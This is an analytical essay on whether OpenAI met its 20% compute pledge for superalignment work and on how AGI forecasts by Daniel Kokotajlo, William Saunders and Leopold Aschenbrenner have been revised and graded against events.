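The Superalignment team very probably got far less than 20% of OpenAI's compute, as the sources reported. OpenAI does not seem to have publicly denied this, and its answer does not contradict it. If the company never promised the compute to that team, it could give the team very little and still keep its promise. The two sides disagree mainly about what OpenAI had promised and whether other teams' work made up the difference.

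Nobody has proven or refuted OpenAI's answer on those points. The only public evidence that the company was upholding the commitment is that Kwon and Altman said so. An outright lie is less likely because a senior executive writing to senators has strong reasons not to tell one. Kwon could still have counted generously, and nobody outside OpenAI can check what he counted without an allocation record.

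### How the readings change the answer

Suppose the compute OpenAI had secured by July 2023 could do 100 units of work a year. The pledge might mean a fixed amount of work equal to a fifth of one year's output, so OpenAI would owe 20 units in total, or 5 a year for four years. Or it might mean a fifth of the machines for all four years, so OpenAI would owe 20 units a year, or 80 in total.

The amount is ambiguous because "compute" can mean either machines or the work they do. The larger amount is perhaps the more natural reading, since a company secures machines, and a machine dedicated to one task normally does nothing else. But the source who listed the possibilities for Kahn evidently thought OpenAI might have meant the smaller amount.

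Suppose the fleet grows until it can do 300 units a year. Five units would be under 2% of that total, and 20 units would be just under 7%. To give safety a fifth of the fleet, OpenAI would have to provide 60 units a year. Altman's post implies that amount if he meant it literally, but the company did not promise it in 2023. If OpenAI owed only 20 units in all and left them until the end, the larger fleet could supply them in about 24 days.

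The real fleet may have grown by much more than that. In a later letter to OpenAI, Senator Elizabeth Warren listed the company's commitments to buy $250 billion of cloud computing from Microsoft, $300 billion from Oracle, and at least 10 gigawatts of computing power from the chipmaker Nvidia. OpenAI will receive this capacity over several years, if it receives all of it. As its capacity grows, a pledge based on its 2023 compute becomes a smaller share of the total.

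OpenAI dissolved the Superalignment team a little over ten months into the four years. By then, OpenAI should have provided slightly more than 4 units at a rate of 5 a year, or about 17 at a rate of 20 a year. If the team had received 4 units, it would have been nowhere near 20%, as the sources said, but almost on schedule for 5 units a year. If OpenAI planned to provide most of the compute in the fourth year, 1 or 2 units might have been enough to be on schedule.

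The result also depends on whose work counts. In an invented example, the Superalignment team used 2 units of compute in the first year, other teams used 3 on superintelligence alignment, and OpenAI used another 15 on the safety of its current models. The total is 2, 5 or 20 units depending on which work is included, so the same use of compute could keep or break the promise.

| Work that counts | Units in the first year | If OpenAI owed 5 that year | If OpenAI owed 20 that year |
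|---|---|---|---|
| The Superalignment team's only | 2 | Short | Short |
| Superintelligence alignment by any team | 5 | Kept | Short |
| All safety work | 20 | Kept | Kept |

In this example, the unnamed sources are right whenever the compute belonged to the team, and OpenAI is right whenever all safety work counts. The announcement best supports counting work on superintelligence alignment by any team, in which case the answer depends on how much compute OpenAI owed each year. If other teams had done almost no such work, OpenAI would have missed even the smaller amount, unless it planned to catch up later.

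OpenAI may still catch up, because the four years have not ended. If it owed a total of 20 units by July 2027, neither the sources in May 2024 nor Kwon two months later could have established whether it would provide them. Dissolving the team did make the compute less likely to go to its original purpose. Axios reported that OpenAI was redistributing the team's work across the company. That work could continue under other managers, but it would no longer have its own budget to compare with the pledge.

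### Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI

Several former OpenAI employees testified under oath in spring 2026 at the trial of Elon Musk's lawsuit. Press coverage of the trial does not appear to include any figure for the compute OpenAI gave to safety, or any testimony about whether it kept the 20% pledge. The court's transcripts and exhibits may contain relevant evidence that reporters did not mention.

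Musk's case concerned his claim that OpenAI had betrayed its charitable mission, not its spending on safety. Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers warned the lawyers to keep to that claim, saying "This is not a trial on the safety risks of artificial intelligence," according to ABC7 News' *Musk v. Altman live updates*. WTOP News' *Could anything but profit steer AI?* (2026) reports that the jury found Musk had missed a legal deadline for suing, so it never decided the merits. The outcome therefore supports neither side of the dispute over compute.

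Witnesses did discuss the cost of compute. Kevin Scott, Microsoft's chief technology officer, testified that OpenAI had wanted help with "very capital-intensive projects like building giant data centers", WTOP News reported. This cost mattered to OpenAI's lawyers because it helped explain why a nonprofit had needed commercial investors. It also suggests an innocent reason for refusing the Superalignment team's requests, that OpenAI didn't have enough chips for everything it wanted to do. But the promise of a fifth of its compute was valuable only because chips were scarce, and OpenAI knew they were scarce when it made the promise.

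Rosie Campbell testified about the loss of OpenAI's long-term safety teams, saying it would be "difficult to achieve the mission without that kind of work being done" (The Mendocino Voice, 2026). In cross-examination, a lawyer asked whether she understood that developing AI required massive amounts of compute. The question was about AI development in general, so her answer could not show how much compute any safety team had received.

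Murati could probably have said more, if the sources were right that she helped to decide on the team's requests. The court saw a video of her deposition in May. *Under Threat of Perjury, OpenAI’s Former CTO Is Admitting Some Very Interesting* (Harrison Dupré, 2026) reports her testimony that Altman had told her OpenAI's lawyers had cleared a new model to skip an internal safety board. Asked whether he had been telling the truth, she said no. Her testimony is a reason to want documents that support Altman's assurance about the 20%, but it is not evidence that the assurance was false.

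### Records that could settle the question

OpenAI's quarterly compute budgets since July 2023 would settle most of the factual questions. They should show what the Superalignment team received before May 2024, which would test both Leike's complaint and the sources' stronger claim. People working on superintelligence alignment now share budgets with people doing other things, so for the period after the team was dissolved, OpenAI would have to break the figures down by project and say which projects it counts. A log of flex requests from every team would show whether OpenAI refused Superalignment more often than other teams.

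OpenAI has a legitimate reason to keep competitors from learning how much compute it has, but it could publish what percentage of the compute it had secured by July 2023 went to superintelligence alignment and what percentage went to the safety of current products. The percentages alone wouldn't reveal how many chips went to either. An outside auditor could check them against OpenAI's records, including what it had counted as "secured".

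Drafts of the announcement and messages between Altman, Leike and Sutskever from the summer of 2023 might show what OpenAI meant to promise, which budgets would not. Somebody presumably worked out how much compute the company could spare before it offered a fifth. If the three expected the team to have 20% of the machines from the start, OpenAI broke its promise in the first year, however much compute it provides later. If OpenAI meant a total for superintelligence alignment over four years, it has until July 2027 to provide it.

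## Daniel Kokotajlo's forecasts and their revisions

Daniel Kokotajlo has published dated forecasts for years. When he left OpenAI in April 2024, he thought AGI was as likely as not to arrive by about 2027. He then founded the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group that released the scenario *AI 2027* in April 2025. By the end of that year, his median forecast had moved to about 2030, and in 2026 he moved it earlier again. He now expects AGI later than he did in 2024, which weakens his original forecast. But newspapers made the change look larger than it was, partly by attributing a colleague's numbers to him.

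### What he expected when he left

*Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) lists Kokotajlo's stated medians back to 2018. In February 2024, two months before he resigned, he wrote that the next three years were "about when we get to 50% chance of AGI", but did not define AGI. He had been more exact in November 2023, when he gave 2027 as his median for the date by which AI could do 99% of the jobs that people then did entirely remotely.

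The project now uses AGI to mean "top-expert-dominating AI", or TED-AI, a system at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. A system might handle almost every remote job and still not meet this standard because it falls short of the best mathematicians or lawyers. Lifland and his co-authors put all the forecasts on one graph, so a small part of the movement since 2024 may come from the change in definition.

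Kokotajlo's median forecast had reached 2027 well before he left OpenAI. It was roughly 2070 in 2018 and 2050 in early 2020, although Lifland inferred both dates from the probabilities Kokotajlo had given for 2040. It had fallen to 2029 by 2021 and to 2027 by December 2022. He joined OpenAI that year, and what he saw there may have influenced him, but ChatGPT came out at about the same time and led many outsiders to shorten their forecasts too.

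People took Kokotajlo seriously partly because of his 2021 essay *What 2026 Looks Like*, which described the coming years of AI in some detail. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* later called it a "somewhat garbled but basically reasonable history" of the four years that followed. The blog's author, Scott Alexander, co-wrote the AI 2027 scenario with Kokotajlo, so this praise came from a collaborator.

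### A scenario's date, the most likely year and the median

*AI 2027* follows a fictional company, OpenBrain, from 2025 to 2027. Its AI becomes a superhuman coder in March 2027, and during that year AI goes from automating all coding to superintelligence. Eli Lifland, who co-wrote the scenario, said in the AXRP podcast episode *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026) that he and his colleagues had found few good scenarios that tried to play events all the way through. A story like this has to give every event a date, whether or not its authors are confident of that date.

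AI 2027 uses the year its authors thought most likely for the arrival of AGI, which is the mode of their forecast. The median, or even-odds date, can be much later. Suppose a forecaster gives AGI a 5% chance of arriving in 2026, 20% in 2027, 15% in 2028 and 10% in 2029, and spreads the other 50% thinly over the following decades. The most likely year is 2027, but the median is the end of 2029, and the chance of AGI by the end of 2027 is only 25%.

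When the scenario came out, Kokotajlo's median was 2028 and Lifland's was 2031. Lifland's median for a superhuman coder alone was 2030, although two versions of the group's forecasting model gave 2027 and 2028. He had added time because he thought the model might be flawed or incomplete. Manuel's *AI 2027*, a forum post sharing the scenario, reproduces its opening prediction that superhuman AI would have an enormous impact "over the next decade". The group therefore never claimed to be sure about 2027. But it put the year in the scenario's title, and a reader who remembered only the title could easily take 2027 for the group's central estimate.

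### The revisions

The table below lists Kokotajlo's median forecasts from the project's own posts. "Coding automation" refers to the project's "automated coder" milestone, the point at which an AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering.

| Date | Coding automation | AGI | Reason or occasion |
|---|---|---|---|
| February 2024 | not given | 2027 | Unchanged since December 2022 |
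| February 2025 | not given | 2028 | A colleague's argument from benchmarks, and a slowdown in pre-training |
| April 2025 | not given | 2028 | Unchanged when *AI 2027* came out |
| August 2025 | not given | End of 2029 | A conversation with the researcher Ryan Greenblatt |
| November 2025 | not given | About 2030 | Progress slower than in the scenario |
| January 2026 | Late 2029 | December 2030 | Forecasts made with a new model |
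| April 2026 | Mid-2028 | About mid-2029 | Faster growth in time horizons, and a lower bar for coding automation |
| August 2026 | Slightly earlier | Before about February 2029 | New methods that gave similar dates |

Kokotajlo said he changed his mind in February 2025 because of an argument by Lifland and Nikola Jurkovic, who estimated when AI would master research benchmarks and then added time for the skills that benchmarks miss. He said he probably found it convincing because events such as the slowdown in pre-training, the first and largest stage of training a model, had already shaped his intuitions. In November he said that things were going "somewhat slower" than in the scenario.

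At the end of December 2025, the group replaced its forecasting model. Kokotajlo, Lifland and colleagues (2025) reported in *AI Futures Model* that the new model predicted full coding automation about three to five years later than the old one. They attributed much of the difference to the new model's assumption that AI would speed up AI research less in the years before it fully automated coding. Kokotajlo's median for AGI moved by less than a year.

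The group also changed the milestone it was forecasting, from the superhuman coder of the 2025 model to an automated coder, which is somewhat less capable and so should arrive sooner. Comparing a 2025 forecast for the superhuman coder with a 2026 forecast for the automated coder therefore underestimates how much the forecast had slipped.

The last two dates in the AGI column are approximate. For April, Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead (2026) wrote in *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* that their medians for TED-AI had moved earlier by about a year and a half, which takes Kokotajlo's from December 2030 to about mid-2029. The August date is based on a reader's comment that Kokotajlo's median was less than two and a half years away, which Lifland did not dispute in his reply. The AI Futures Project had published no further update by late November.

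### The early 2030s and 2034

In January 2026 several newspapers reported that Kokotajlo had pushed back his forecasts to the early 2030s for fully autonomous coding and 2034 for superintelligence. His own median for fully autonomous coding was late 2029, and he expected superintelligence about a year after that.

Lifland and colleagues said the Guardian, the Independent, the Daily Mirror, the Washington Post and the business magazine Inc. had each made at least one of several mistakes. Most of these outlets had taken their dates from the new model's website, which by default showed a forecast based on Lifland's assumptions. A note in the top left corner explained this, but the reporters attributed the dates to Kokotajlo. After the articles appeared, the group changed the default to Kokotajlo's assumptions.

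The website's default dates weren't Lifland's medians either. The site ran the model once with each of its many uncertain inputs set to its median, which can give a different date from the median of thousands of runs with varied inputs. Suppose AGI requires two independent breakthroughs, each with a 50% chance of happening by 2030. With both set to their medians, AGI arrives in 2030, but the chance that both have happened by then is only 25%, so the true median is later.

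Judging by Lifland's figures, the difference was large. His median for TED-AI was January 2035, which he described as a year and a half earlier than the model's output. That implies about mid-2036 for the model. Yet the single run shown on the website reached superintelligence, a more advanced milestone, in 2034.

The newspapers correctly reported that the forecasts had slipped, but they got the size of Kokotajlo's shift wrong because they compared these dates with 2027, which had been the most likely year and not a median. That comparison would have shown a delay even if nobody had changed their mind. Kokotajlo's median for AGI had moved about two and a half years, from 2028 to December 2030, and Lifland's had moved about three and a half.

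Lifland and colleagues admitted that they were partly to blame, because they had not reported their old medians or their new most likely year very prominently. Some of the coverage was also more careful than their complaint suggests. The Irish Examiner's *AI expert delays timeline for its possible destruction of humanity*, which has almost the same headline as the Guardian's article, reported that 2027 had been a "most likely" guess and that some of the team had expected a later date. Lifland and colleagues wrote to the publications, and the only one that replied denied that anything was wrong with its article.

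*AI 2040: Plan A*, which the group published in July 2026, could easily be misunderstood in a similar way. Superintelligence arrives in 2040 in the plan, but Rodriguez and Cox (2026), introducing an interview with Kokotajlo recorded that month, explain that it is a proposal for the United States and China to agree to slow AI down. The group gave something like it only a 5–20% chance of happening. Kokotajlo's median for the full automation of AI research was still the end of 2028.

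### Time horizons and the April revision

The group relied heavily on METR's time horizons when it brought its forecasts forward in April 2026. A model's time horizon is the length of task it can complete at a given success rate, measured by how long the task would take a skilled person. For example, a model with an 80% time horizon of one hour succeeds on 80% of tasks that would take that person an hour. The group estimates how fast time horizons are growing and how long they would have to be before a company could do without human programmers.

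Kokotajlo shortened his estimate of the horizon's doubling time from five and a half months to four. METR had released a new version of its measurements, which showed a faster trend, and newly tested models, including Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, had kept up the fast growth seen since 2024. He also cut the 80% horizon he thought an automated coder would need from three years to one.

In a simplified calculation that starts from a one-hour horizon and counts a working year as 2,000 hours, reaching three years takes about 12.6 doublings, or 69 months at the old rate and 50 at the new one. Reaching one year takes about 11 doublings, or 44 months at the new rate. The faster growth therefore saves about 19 months, and lowering the requirement from three years to one saves about 6 more. Kokotajlo's actual dates are earlier because he expects the growth to accelerate as AI starts to speed up its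 own development.

The measurements of new models are evidence others can check. The lower requirement is more of a judgement, which Kokotajlo explained by the "impressiveness" of Opus 4.6. He may be right, but no measurement shows that a one-year horizon is enough. By August the group itself was calling this a huge weakness of the method. It was unclear what horizon an automated coder needed, or whether any finite horizon would be enough, and people disagreed strongly about how much the trend would accelerate.

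Early measurements of how much AI helped real programmers were also far less impressive than the time horizons. In a randomized trial by METR, open-source developers using early-2025 tools took longer when they were allowed to use AI. Lifland cited this result as one reason for moving his AGI median from 2031 to 2033 in July 2025. The tools have improved a lot since then, but the trial showed that a model can do well on test tasks without making experienced developers faster.

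Kokotajlo and his colleagues had other reasons for the April change. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, was earning more than $2.5 billion a year by early February, nine months after its release. Some researchers at AI companies still expected automated research sooner than the group did, but the group gave these predictions only a little weight because many other researchers expected it later.

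### The August revision

In August the group added two ways of forecasting when an automated coder will arrive that do not depend on time horizons. One uses the leading AI company's revenue. The other uses coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up programmers at AI companies. An uplift of 2 means they work twice as fast. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) prefer the uplift method in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*.

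In its simplest form, the method assumes that the gain from AI, which is the uplift minus 1, doubles at a steady rate. Kokotajlo put the current uplift at 2, the doubling time at five months, and the uplift of an automated coder at 20. The gain must grow from 1 to 19, which takes about 4.2 doublings, or 21 months. If the count starts in mid-August 2026, an automated coder would arrive in May 2028.

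The forecast date depends heavily on the current uplift, which nobody knows well. Anthropic's staff estimated it at 4 in an internal survey, which would bring the date forward to about September 2027. A METR study found an uplift between 1.04 and 1.2, although METR thought this was too low because people who expected AI to help them were less willing to take part. An uplift of 1.2 would put the date at about May 2029, and 1.04 would put it in spring 2030.

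Kokotajlo was "struck" that time horizons, revenue and uplift all gave nearly the same date, and he took this as a reason to be somewhat more confident. It's a fairly weak reason, because he already had a date in mind and had to guess several of the inputs, including how much revenue a company would have when it automated coding. He and his co-authors acknowledged that they might have been unconsciously biased towards confirming their existing views, though they tried not to look at the results while choosing the inputs.

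His colleagues expected later dates from the same evidence. In April, Lifland's median for an automated coder was mid-2030, two years later than Kokotajlo's, and the gap between their AGI forecasts was no smaller in August. Brendan Halstead, who published his first forecast that month, put the chance of an automated coder at 60% by January 2030 and 80% by January 2035.

The August update also made all the group's forecasts from then on conditional on AI progressing as fast as was technically feasible. Before that, the group had never been clear about whether it was predicting what would actually happen or what would happen if nobody slowed AI down, and different members had assumed different things. Under the new assumption, if a government restricts AI development and Kokotajlo's date passes without AGI, his forecast will not have failed. The change is reasonable, since a forecaster may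 understand the technology much better than politics, but it makes the forecast harder to score.

### Grading the scenario

The group also checked *AI 2027* against events, which tests the forecast without waiting for AGI. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (February 2026), Lifland and Kokotajlo concluded that measurable progress had gone at about 65% of the scenario's pace. They scored each prediction, where 1 means reality kept pace with the scenario and 0.5 means it moved half as fast. They grouped the predictions into categories such as compute and averaged the categories.

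The grade depends a good deal on the averaging method. Combining the categories in different ways gave between 58% and 66%, while the 15 individual predictions had a mean of 75% and a median of 84%. The authors preferred the lower figures because seven of the 15 predictions were about compute, and they did not want compute to dominate the result. That choice seems right, and it is more credible because it lowers the grade of their own scenario.

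The scenario's forecast for SWE-bench Verified, a test of programming skill, was much too high. It predicted that the best score would rise from 72% to 85% by mid-2025, but the score reached only 74.5%, about a fifth of the predicted gain. Its forecast of OpenAI's annual revenue was much closer, at $18 billion compared with an actual figure of about $20 billion. Other forecasters also overestimated progress on SWE-bench. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* analyses a survey whose respondents expected a score of 88% by the end of the year, when the actual score was 81%. The respondents also underestimated the AI companies' total revenue by about half.

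The forecast's grade on time horizons depends on which curve is used. METR's 80% horizon had grown at 1.04 times the pace of a typical run of the 2025 model in which the superhuman coder arrived in March 2027. But the graph published with the scenario mistakenly showed a steeper curve, and the horizon had grown at only 0.66 times the pace of that curve. The lower number is the right one for judging the forecast as readers saw it in April 2025.

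The AI Futures Project's estimate of how much AI speeds up AI research also fell well short of the scenario, mostly because its initial estimate was too high. The project explained in reply to a reader that its estimate for early 2025 predated METR's trial. By late 2025, it thought the speedup had only reached about the level it had first estimated for the start of the year.

In August the group raised the overall grade to between 70% and 90%, and Kokotajlo used 75%. Some of the improvement was probably real. Someone who appears to be one of the scenario's authors wrote in a reply on the blog Second Thoughts that OpenAI's valuation was now about on schedule, after moving at only 44% of the predicted speed in the February grading. But the group had dropped its oldest predictions, including those for mid-2025 benchmarks, on which the scenario had done badly. Without a grade for the same predictions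 at both dates, it is hard to say how much faster progress had become.

The scenario has its takeoff starting at the beginning of 2027, about 21 months after publication. The grade implies a later start. At 65% of the scenario's pace, those 21 months would stretch to about 32, and the takeoff would start at the end of 2027. At 75%, they would stretch to 28, and it would start in August 2027. Lifland and Kokotajlo cautioned in February that growth in compute and staff would probably slow down, and with that adjustment their model moved the start to mid-2028.

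Some of the scenario's political predictions have not come true. It predicted that by mid-2026 the Chinese government would have merged the country's AI projects and made computing power a priority, but the authors conceded that this seemed not to have happened. They called their prediction about public awareness of AI their biggest error, though they suspected they had chosen a poor survey to measure it. Neither prediction has much bearing on when AGI will arrive, but both mattered to the story.

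### What critics made of the 2025 revision

The later dates fit the views of critics such as Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist who has long argued that language models alone will not lead to AGI. Malcolm Murray, an author of the *International AI Safety Report*, told reporters in January 2026 that many other people had pushed their forecasts back, "as they realise how jagged AI performance is". By jagged he meant that AI does some tasks very well and others surprisingly badly.

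By then it was reasonable to conclude that Kokotajlo had expected AGI too soon. His median had moved later several times in a year, and he had said that events were running behind the scenario. That conclusion still holds, because even after the revisions of April and August 2026, his median for AGI was at least a year later than the one he held when he left OpenAI.

Kokotajlo's forecasts had been slipping, but within three months of the newspaper reports he had moved his median date for an automated coder about a year and a half earlier. A run of revisions in one direction is a poor guide to the next, because a forecaster who expects to keep moving a date later should move it all the way at once.

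Murray's point about jaggedness is harder to judge. Time horizons and coding uplift both concern software, where AI improved very quickly in 2026. The group's AGI dates also depend on automated coding soon leading to the automation of research, and then of nearly everything else. Nothing that happened in 2026 has ruled out AI becoming excellent at programming while remaining mediocre at science, in which case the forecasts for an automated coder could prove accurate and those for AGI could fail.

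### Scoring a forecast

Forecasters commonly score predictions with the Brier score, which is the squared difference between the probability given and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower scores are better. Suppose one forecaster gives AGI a 40% chance of arriving by a certain date, and another gives it 5%.

| Outcome | Score of the 40% forecast | Score of the 5% forecast |
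|---|---|---|
| No AGI by the date | 0.40² = 0.16 | 0.05² = 0.0025 |
| AGI by the date | 0.60² = 0.36 | 0.95² = 0.9025 |

If AGI does not arrive, the second forecaster scores better by about 0.16, and if it does, the first scores better by about 0.54. Nearly ruling out something that happens is penalized much more than taking seriously something that doesn't.

One result is not enough to tell who is the better forecaster; that takes a fairly long record. If the real chance was 40%, the first forecaster was exactly right, but the second will still get the better score 60% of the time, because that is how often AGI will fail to arrive. Over 20 separate questions of the same kind, the second forecaster would come out ahead only if the event happened four times or fewer, which has about a 5% chance.

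AGI forecasts provide few independent tests of a forecaster's accuracy. Someone who gives probabilities for 2027, 2028 and 2029 has made three forecasts, but a single arrival in 2030 would settle them all. Comparing forecasters also requires that they mean the same thing. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* gives "powerful AI" by early 2027 a chance of about 6%, and defines the term so that the prediction can fail. Kokotajlo's 50% forecast from February 2024 covers nearly the same period, but he used a different term and didn't define it.

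Kokotajlo's median will get a Brier score of 0.25 whatever happens by early 2027, because a 50% forecast is equally far from both outcomes. Scoring him properly would require the probabilities he gave for other dates, such as 2025 or 2035. His record on other subjects can't replace them. He was right that Microsoft had tested GPT-4 in India, but he was reporting what colleagues believed had already happened. The smaller predictions in *AI 2027*, about revenue, benchmarks and compute, are a better test of his forecasting, especially if someone who didn't help write the scenario grades them.

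## Forecasts of AGI by about 2027 that have not come due

Two other former OpenAI employees made forecasts in 2024 that are easily remembered as predictions of AGI by 2027. Leopold Aschenbrenner published his in June, two months after OpenAI dismissed him, and William Saunders, who had resigned, gave his to the US Senate in September. Both forecasts are untested because neither date has arrived. Saunders hedged so heavily that he could still be right if AGI did not arrive by his date. Aschenbrenner also made a series of predictions with earlier dates, several of which can already be checked.

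### The hedges and the definitions

Saunders (2024), in *Written Testimony of William Saunders*, told a Senate subcommittee that significant gaps remained, but that he believed it "plausible that an AGI system could be built in as little as three years". He used OpenAI's definition of AGI, "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work", which he explained as AI that could act on its own for long periods and do most human jobs. He was impressed by o1, the reasoning model OpenAI had announced a few days earlier. He said OpenAI's systems had just gone from failing to qualify for an international computer science competition, which he had trained for years for at school, to winning a gold medal.

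Saunders offered three years as the shortest plausible time to AGI, not the most likely. Three years from the hearing is 17 September 2027. If that day passes without AGI, his testimony will look only slightly worse.

The forecast lost some of its hedging when others repeated it. TIME (2024) fairly reported that Saunders and others thought AGI "may be in as little as three years". The Decoder's headline, *AGI system could be built in as little as three years*, quotes Saunders exactly but omits the word "plausible", which came just before the quoted words.

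In *Situational Awareness*, a 165-page series of essays, Aschenbrenner (2024) called AGI by 2027 "strikingly plausible", then made a much stronger claim later in the same chapter, "We are on course for AGI by 2027." He added that "the error bars are large" and that progress could stall if companies ran out of training data, but he gave no probability. He said he had relied on public information, his own ideas, general knowledge of the field and San Francisco gossip, which is a reason not to treat the forecast as a leak of what OpenAI knew.

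He defined AGI in two ways. One passage describes a system that could "fully do the work of an AI researcher or engineer", and another describes the systems of 2027 as able to automate basically all cognitive jobs, meaning any that people could do remotely. The first definition is probably easier to meet. His calculations run to the end of 2027, so it would be unfair to call him wrong before 1 January 2028, and fair then only if no AI can do an AI researcher's job.

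### Counting factors of ten

Aschenbrenner measured progress in orders of magnitude (OOMs), or factors of ten, so a tripling is about half an OOM. He estimated how many OOMs separated OpenAI's GPT-2 (2019) from GPT-4 (2023), and how many more would follow by the end of 2027.

He began with training compute, calculating from Epoch AI's estimates that GPT-4 had used 3,000 to 10,000 times as much as GPT-2, or roughly 3.5 to 4 factors of ten. Part of that increase came from OpenAI's one-time move from a small experiment to a whole data centre, so for the next four years he used the longer trend of about half a factor of ten a year. At that rate, compute would grow by two more factors of ten by the end of 2027, which he thought very likely. He thought three were plausible.

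Better algorithms let a company reach the same performance with less compute. Between 2012 and 2021, researchers cut the compute needed for a given level of image recognition about tenfold every two years. Epoch AI found a similar rate for language models, though with wider error bars, because the leading companies had stopped publishing their methods. Aschenbrenner expected better algorithms to provide the equivalent of 10 to 1,000 times more compute, with a best guess of 100 times.

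These gains multiply, so their factors of ten add. He counted between 4.5 and 6 factors of ten from GPT-2 to GPT-4 and projected between 3 and 6 more over the following four years, with a best guess of about 5. That guess is a little generous, because the two trends alone contribute two each. Their total of four is a 10,000-fold increase instead of the 100,000-fold one he announced, and it is below his lowest estimate for the earlier jump. To reach five, a company would have to build a training cluster costing about $100 billion by the end of 2027, or algorithms would have to improve faster than usual.

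The remaining source of progress in Aschenbrenner's forecast was "unhobbling", his term for changes that let people get more out of a model they already have, such as letting it reason step by step, giving it tools, and training it on human feedback. In METR's tests, GPT-4's base model completed 5% of a set of tasks, the released version 20%, and a version with better training and tools nearly 40%. He admitted that such gains were hard to express as an equivalent increase in compute, so he left them out of his total and treated them as an extra that would turn chatbots into something like remote colleagues.

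He expected language models to improve greatly by reasoning for longer. He suggested that if they behaved like programs that play the board game Hex, going from hundreds of tokens of reasoning to millions, an increase of about 10,000-fold, might be equivalent to a 1,000-fold increase in training compute. This was probably his best technical prediction, as OpenAI announced o1, which is built around longer reasoning, three months later.

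The last step in the argument is an analogy in which GPT-2 had roughly the abilities of a preschooler and GPT-4 those of a smart high-school student, so another jump of that size should produce an expert. A critique published by Lawfare objected that models and people have very different strengths. Few high-school students could write a grocery list in iambic pentameter, but nearly all can be trusted not to invent cases for a legal brief. The analogy is the weakest point in the argument because, although compute can be counted, nobody knows how many factors of ten separate a good student from a working researcher, or whether further scaling would close the gap.

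Delisle (2025), in *Situational Awareness: A One-Year Retrospective*, checked the measurable part of Aschenbrenner's forecast against public data up to June 2025. He found that the estimates "mostly check out" but warned that such work is inherently noisy. This supports Aschenbrenner's predictions about the inputs to AI models, but not his separate predictions about what the models would be able to do.

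### Predictions that can already be checked

Others have since graded the whole series. *Situational Awareness: A Two-Year Scorecard* (2026) rates three predictions as on track, one as clearly wrong, two as open and two as too early to grade. Dubach (2026), in *Aschenbrenner's Receipts*, counted eight confirmed and eight falsified. The totals depend on which predictions a grader picks, so it is more useful to assess each prediction separately.

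The investment total below comes from Tom's Hardware (2026), which added up the plans of Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta. Epoch AI ranked Colossus 2 as the largest working AI data centre in September 2026. The scores on GPQA, a test of PhD-level science questions, come from Dubach.

| Prediction | Due | Figure | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI earns revenue at a rate of $10 billion a year | Late 2024 or early 2025 | $6 billion in 2024, over $20 billion in 2025 | Missed, probably by months |
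| A big technology company earns $100 billion a year from AI | Mid-2026 | $60 billion in March 2026 | Missed, as far as is known |
| World investment in AI reaches about $500 billion a year | About 2026 | $725 billion planned by four companies | Met |
| The largest training cluster draws about 1 gigawatt | About 2026 | 0.95 gigawatts at Colossus 2 | Met |
| Models master GPQA | Within one or two generations | 94%, against about 80% for experts | Met |
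| Models outpace many college graduates | 2025 or 2026 | No agreed measure | Undecided |
| World investment in AI passes $1 trillion a year | 2027 | Not yet due | Undecided |
| The US government has an AGI project under way | Late 2026 to 2028 | None announced | Undecided |

The investment figure includes some non-AI spending, but it also leaves out every other company, so the prediction still holds. Colossus 2 is slightly less certain, because a data centre that size might not use all its power to train one model. Dubach also credits Aschenbrenner with seeing early that electricity would hold companies back more than chips would.

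The $60 billion figure comes from *How did Leo do?* (2026), an evaluation that Jamie Harris published after having Anthropic's model Claude do the analysis. The evaluation called revenue the clearest miss. A reader replied that being off by less than a factor of two, with time still left, wasn't bad.

Part of the error in Aschenbrenner's revenue forecast came from his own arithmetic. He extended a trend in which OpenAI's revenue had doubled in six months, to a rate of $2 billion a year in February 2024. At that pace, reaching $100 billion takes about 5.6 doublings, or 34 months, which ends in December 2026 rather than in the middle of the year, as he forecast. He also assumed that a company as large as Google or Microsoft would reach $100 billion at the pace of a start-up. OpenAI's revenue may have stayed close to the trend, which gives about $72 billion for late September 2026. Axios, citing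 unnamed sources, reported then that the company's annual recurring revenue was near $70 billion. But The Business Times had reported just over $40 billion in mid-August, when the trend gives $64 billion, so the close match in September may be luck.

In the introduction on his website, Aschenbrenner wrote that machines would outpace "many college graduates" by 2025 or 2026. A PDF copy of the series omits the word "many", which makes the prediction stronger. Models plainly beat most graduates in exams, but whether they outpace graduates at work depends on the job and on how much help the model gets.

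Some graders have been too quick to reject Aschenbrenner's forecasts about government. In the chapter *IV. The Project*, he expected the leading laboratories to merge more or less voluntarily, Congress to appropriate trillions of dollars and democracies to form a coalition. Dubach counted all three forecasts as falsified by May 2026. But they were parts of a national project that Aschenbrenner expected to be under way "by late 26/27/28", so they are not yet due.

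There has been some movement toward the government taking charge of AI companies' research. *America's Superintelligence Project* (2025) notes that a US congressional commission on China formally recommended a "Manhattan Project for AGI". In September 2026, the Associated Press reported that President Trump and six technology executives had signed an accord on superintelligence. The accord falls far short of government control because it is voluntary and leaves the companies to police themselves.

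Aschenbrenner's clearest miss, according to the two-year scorecard, was a prediction with no date. He thought open-source developers would find it much harder to compete as the leading companies kept their discoveries secret. In an earlier comment on *How did Leo do?*, the scorecard's author estimated that the Chinese models DeepSeek V4 and Qwen were only about three to six months behind the best models. Some readers there argued that Chinese companies keep up partly by training on the output of American models, and the author wondered in reply whether "wrong" was too strong. Aschenbrenner may have been right about the secrecy but overestimated how much it would protect the leading companies' advantage.

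His correct predictions are mostly about investment, hardware and test scores. Growth in these areas makes AGI by 2027 somewhat more likely than if investment had stopped, but it was also easier to extrapolate.

### Whether GPT-6 Astra counts

The release of GPT-6 Astra in September 2026 raised the possibility that AGI had come early. OpenAI claimed in its announcement that the model "saturates ARC-AGI-3", a test in which a program has to work out the rules of unfamiliar environments, all of which people can solve. The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the test, recorded a score of 99.9% with software that used OpenAI's own features for managing the model's context, but 62.7% on the same day with the standard software the foundation uses to compare companies. The foundation wrote that it was not claiming Astra was AGI.

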